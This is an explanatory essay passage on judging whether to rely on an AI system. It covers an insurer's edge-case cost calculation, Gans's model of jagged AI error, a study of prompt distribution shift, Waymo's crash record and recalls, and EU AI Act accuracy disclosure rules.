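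A few errors may cost far more than the rest, which is a problem for the cost premise. An average of €1,000 could come from 43 errors that cost €20 each and one that costs €43,140. If one edge error in 44 is that expensive, an evaluator who works out the cost of the 44 errors in System A's edge set has a 36% chance of seeing no expensive ones and would then put the average at €20.

However, the insurer only needs to know whether the average cost of an edge error is above or below the break-even point. System A is cheaper than the staff as long as that average is below €1,185. Because edge accuracy was measured on only 200 cases, the true break-even point could be anywhere from about €920 to €1,550. An insurer that is confident the average is below €500 can go ahead, while one that estimates €1,000 can't tell whether System A is cheaper. The insurer could also send all claims above a certain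 amount to staff, which limits the cost of any single mistake.

### Edge cases that nobody collected

System A's 78% accuracy was measured on the edge cases that the evaluator collected. Suppose a tenth of the edge claims in real use come with handwritten foreign invoices, which the edge set doesn't include, and System A gets all of those claims wrong. Its accuracy on real edge claims then falls to 70%, the cost rises to €6.74 per claim, and the staff are cheaper. Accuracy on other kinds of edge case does little to predict this drop, since Boglioni and colleagues found that doing well on one unfamiliar test set doesn't reliably mean doing well on another.

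The best reply is to test the system on the insurer's own claims before relying on it. For a few months, System A could process every claim alongside the staff without its answers affecting the outcome. The staff settle the claims anyway, so their decisions would provide most of the correct answers for checking System A at no extra cost. A sample of 10,000 claims would contain about 200 edge cases in their natural proportions, including the foreign invoices.

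A trial like this can still miss the rarest kinds of claim. If mistakes on these claims would be very expensive, the insurer needs test cases written to cover them, or a rule that sends any claim unlike those in the trial to a person.

### How often edge cases come up

At these costs, System A is cheaper than the staff only if edge cases make up less than 2.4% of claims. If the estimate of 2% comes from a sample of 1,000 claims with 20 edge cases, the true share could be from 1.3% to 3.1%, and the cost from about €3.65 to €7.50 per claim. With 200 edge cases in 10,000 claims, the range narrows to between 1.7% and 2.3%, so its upper end is just below the limit. Measuring the share takes fairly little work, because the insurer can sort claims into edge and routine cases without knowing the right answers.

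A published benchmark can't replace this count, because its mix of cases may differ greatly from the insurer's. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows how users can run into a system's weak areas more often than one might expect. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, represents all possible tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answer at randomly scattered points and estimates the answers in between from the nearest of these points on each side. Its expected error is zero at these points and largest halfway between neighboring ones.

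Some of the gaps between known points are short and others are long. Gans compares them to the spans of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone at a random place on the bridge has an 80% chance of being on a long span, so the average span under that person is

$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}$$

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The same thing happens to a task at a random place on Gans's line. If there are on average $\lambda$ known points per unit of length, the average gap $X$ is $1/\lambda$. The chance that a task falls in a gap is proportional to the gap's length, so the average gap around a task is

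$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} = \frac{2/\lambda^2}{1/\lambda} = \frac{2}{\lambda}$$

A typical task therefore falls in a gap twice as long as the average one. The factor is two when the known points are scattered completely at random, 1.36 for the bridge, and would be 1 if the points were evenly spaced.

Gans measures expected squared error, which averages $X/6$ in a gap of length $X$. Users therefore face an average of $1/(3\lambda)$, while someone who assumed that tasks fall in average gaps would expect $1/(6\lambda)$. A benchmark would make this mistake if it took one question from each gap regardless of width, and it could underestimate error even more if it took most of its questions from areas that the training data cover densely. A benchmark that samples tasks as users encounter them would give the right average. The model therefore gives a reason to check how benchmark makers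 choose questions, but it doesn't imply that real error rates are twice the published ones.

More training data or a larger model increases $\lambda$ and shortens all the gaps, but the typical task still falls in a gap twice as long as the average. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist as benchmark scores improve. This explanation is only partly convincing because the errors also shrink, so after each improvement, fewer tasks have more error than a user can tolerate.

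Let $q$ be the squared error at which using the AI is no better than doing without it. In Gans's model, a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones should adopt the AI only if $q$ is at least $1/(3\lambda)$. At that threshold, this user gains nothing on average, but Gans's formula implies that a user who could see the expected error of every answer, and ignored the bad ones, would get about a third of the value of a perfect AI. Real confidence scores are much less informative, so the gain from letting a system decline cases would be smaller.

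Gans assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real tasks probably cluster where training data are plentiful, because people both ask and write about common subjects, and this would make users' experience better than the model predicts. A working paper from the same year allows for different mixes of tasks. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, finds that an organisation's losses exceed the benchmark's exactly when the tasks it most often gives the system are those the system handles worst.

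Suppose a system gets 99%, 95% and 70% of cases right in three categories. A benchmark that weights the categories equally would give an average of 88%. An organisation with 80%, 15% and 5% of its work in those categories would see about 97% accuracy, while one with 10%, 20% and 70% would see about 78%. Gans therefore asks providers to report performance by category, so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

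Even a correct average share of unusual claims can mislead, because these claims may arrive in clusters. After a hailstorm, an insurer may receive more of them in a week than in the rest of the year. If System A passes them to staff, the staff have to handle them all at once.

### When the users or the system change

The share of edge cases can also change over time. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied how much this matters for language models, using real requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. They further trained three small open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on requests from one period, group of users or place, then tested each model on requests from a later period or a different group or place.

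For comparison, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on requests that matched the test. GPT-4o judged which copy gave the better response. The 27 training sets and three models produced 81 trained models, which they compared in 192 settings.

| What changed between training and test | Original copy lost | Original copy won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Group of users | 87% | 2% | 9% |
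| Place | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as a 73% average loss, meaning that the original copy lost 73% of comparisons to the matched one on average. This isn't a fall in accuracy, because the original copy could lose most comparisons and still give acceptable answers if the matched copy's answers were slightly better. The figures measure how much retraining on the right requests would help, but they don't directly measure how much a system gets worse after release.

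Time alone had a modest effect. Excluding ties, the original copy won about 45% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. The effects of group and place were much larger, and a little puzzling. On the researchers' main measure of similarity, where 1 means identical, requests from different groups resembled each other more (0.61) than requests from different periods did (0.54), yet the original copies lost twice as often.

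Part of the reason may be that the matched copy in the time tests was also trained on earlier requests, so the two copies had similar training. Some heavy users also sent nearly the same request repeatedly. The researchers kept the test requests out of the training data, but the matched copy may still have been trained on close variants of them.

An insurer should therefore be careful about extending a system to new customers or a new country, even if it has worked well for a year. But the study used small models with specialised training, and the effect on the largest models could be much weaker.

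Relying on a system can change how people use it, which is harder to address than ordinary drift. If System A overpays a certain kind of odd claim, some customers will find out and submit more of them. Staff may also check less carefully after months of seeing mostly right answers. No test before release can measure these reactions, because they haven't happened yet.

The developer can also change the system, for example by replacing the model behind it. The insurer can respond to such changes by treating its decision to rely on the system as temporary. It can test every new version on a private set of edge cases and count the edge cases among its claims each month. If the share of edge cases rose from 2% to 3% of 10,000 monthly claims, the insurer would see about 300 instead of 200, an increase far larger than chance would explain.

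### Driverless cars and the field record

With enough experience of a system in use, one can count the harm it causes and skip most of the argument. Driverless cars provide the most evidence of this kind. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles would be enough. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

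That is the minimum, since it assumes there are no deaths at all. The other rows of the table allow for some failures.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than people's | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

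Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove self-driving cars safe by test driving them before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, the cars of its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly as taxis. Most of the evidence was therefore gathered while people were already relying on the cars.

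Waymo publishes its own crash rates and obviously has an interest in them. They cover all crashes on ordinary streets, whoever was at fault, and compare them with police records for human drivers in the same areas. These are the rates per million miles that Waymo gives through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
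| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be roughly 74%. Waymo publishes the underlying data, and peer-reviewed papers describe its method. The company acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare deaths reliably.

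The most useful independent check is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The mileage still came from Waymo, because companies don't have to disclose it. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small, and Waymo's later figures for the city show far fewer injury crashes than for human drivers.

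These are strong results for ordinary city driving, but the averages combine crash types with very different results. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where the human rate would predict 404, but in front-to-rear collisions they had 88 against a predicted 169. The figures also pool many versions of the software and cover no significant snow.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The water swept it into a creek, according to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026). On roads with higher speed limits, the software could slow down for standing water and then drive into it anyway. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated the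 defect was present in all of them. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas one human driver's misjudgement of a flood is weak evidence of how other drivers would act.

On the same day, Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather. This in effect narrowed the operational design domain, leaving more flooded roads outside it. The company was still working on a full remedy in mid-May, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026).

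The flood had no effect on the crash rates in the table because San Antonio isn't one of the five areas they cover and nobody was in the car. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another recall, issued after cars drove past signs for closed ramps. The crash rates also exclude freeways. A system can therefore have a good average over hundreds of millions of miles and still have serious weaknesses in places or conditions that contribute few or none of those miles.

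Waymo's test set may have included a flooded road. The developers had evidently thought of standing water, since the cars slowed down. The failure required both standing water and a faster road, and testing every pair of conditions might have caught it.

Other failures are much harder to find with separate test cases. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars reached junctions without working traffic lights and sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that the staff couldn't keep up, and cars stalled in traffic. Each request may have been sensible on its own, and a test that scored cars one at a time could have marked every one of them correct. The field record also includes how other drivers react to the cars and the injuries from the resulting crashes, which an answer key doesn't contain.

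### What EU law requires developers to declare

The insurer needs separate accuracy figures for routine and edge cases to make its calculation, so it matters whether developers have to provide them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers, called "providers" in the Act, must state the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or set health insurance prices. Systems that settle ordinary claims probably don't count as high-risk, and cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws.

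Article 15 doesn't mention edge cases or require developers to declare accuracy on them separately. If System A were high-risk, its developer could apparently comply by declaring an overall accuracy of 95.64% and naming the metric. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their environment, but it sets no score for resilience.

Article 13 goes a little further by requiring the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups of people. A developer who knows that accuracy falls to 78% on edge cases would struggle to argue that this requirement doesn't cover them. Even so, a general warning of lower accuracy on unusual cases might be enough to comply, and a buyer can't calculate a cost from that.

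These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A buyer who wants the accuracy on edge cases before then, or wants it as a number at any time, should ask for it in the contract.
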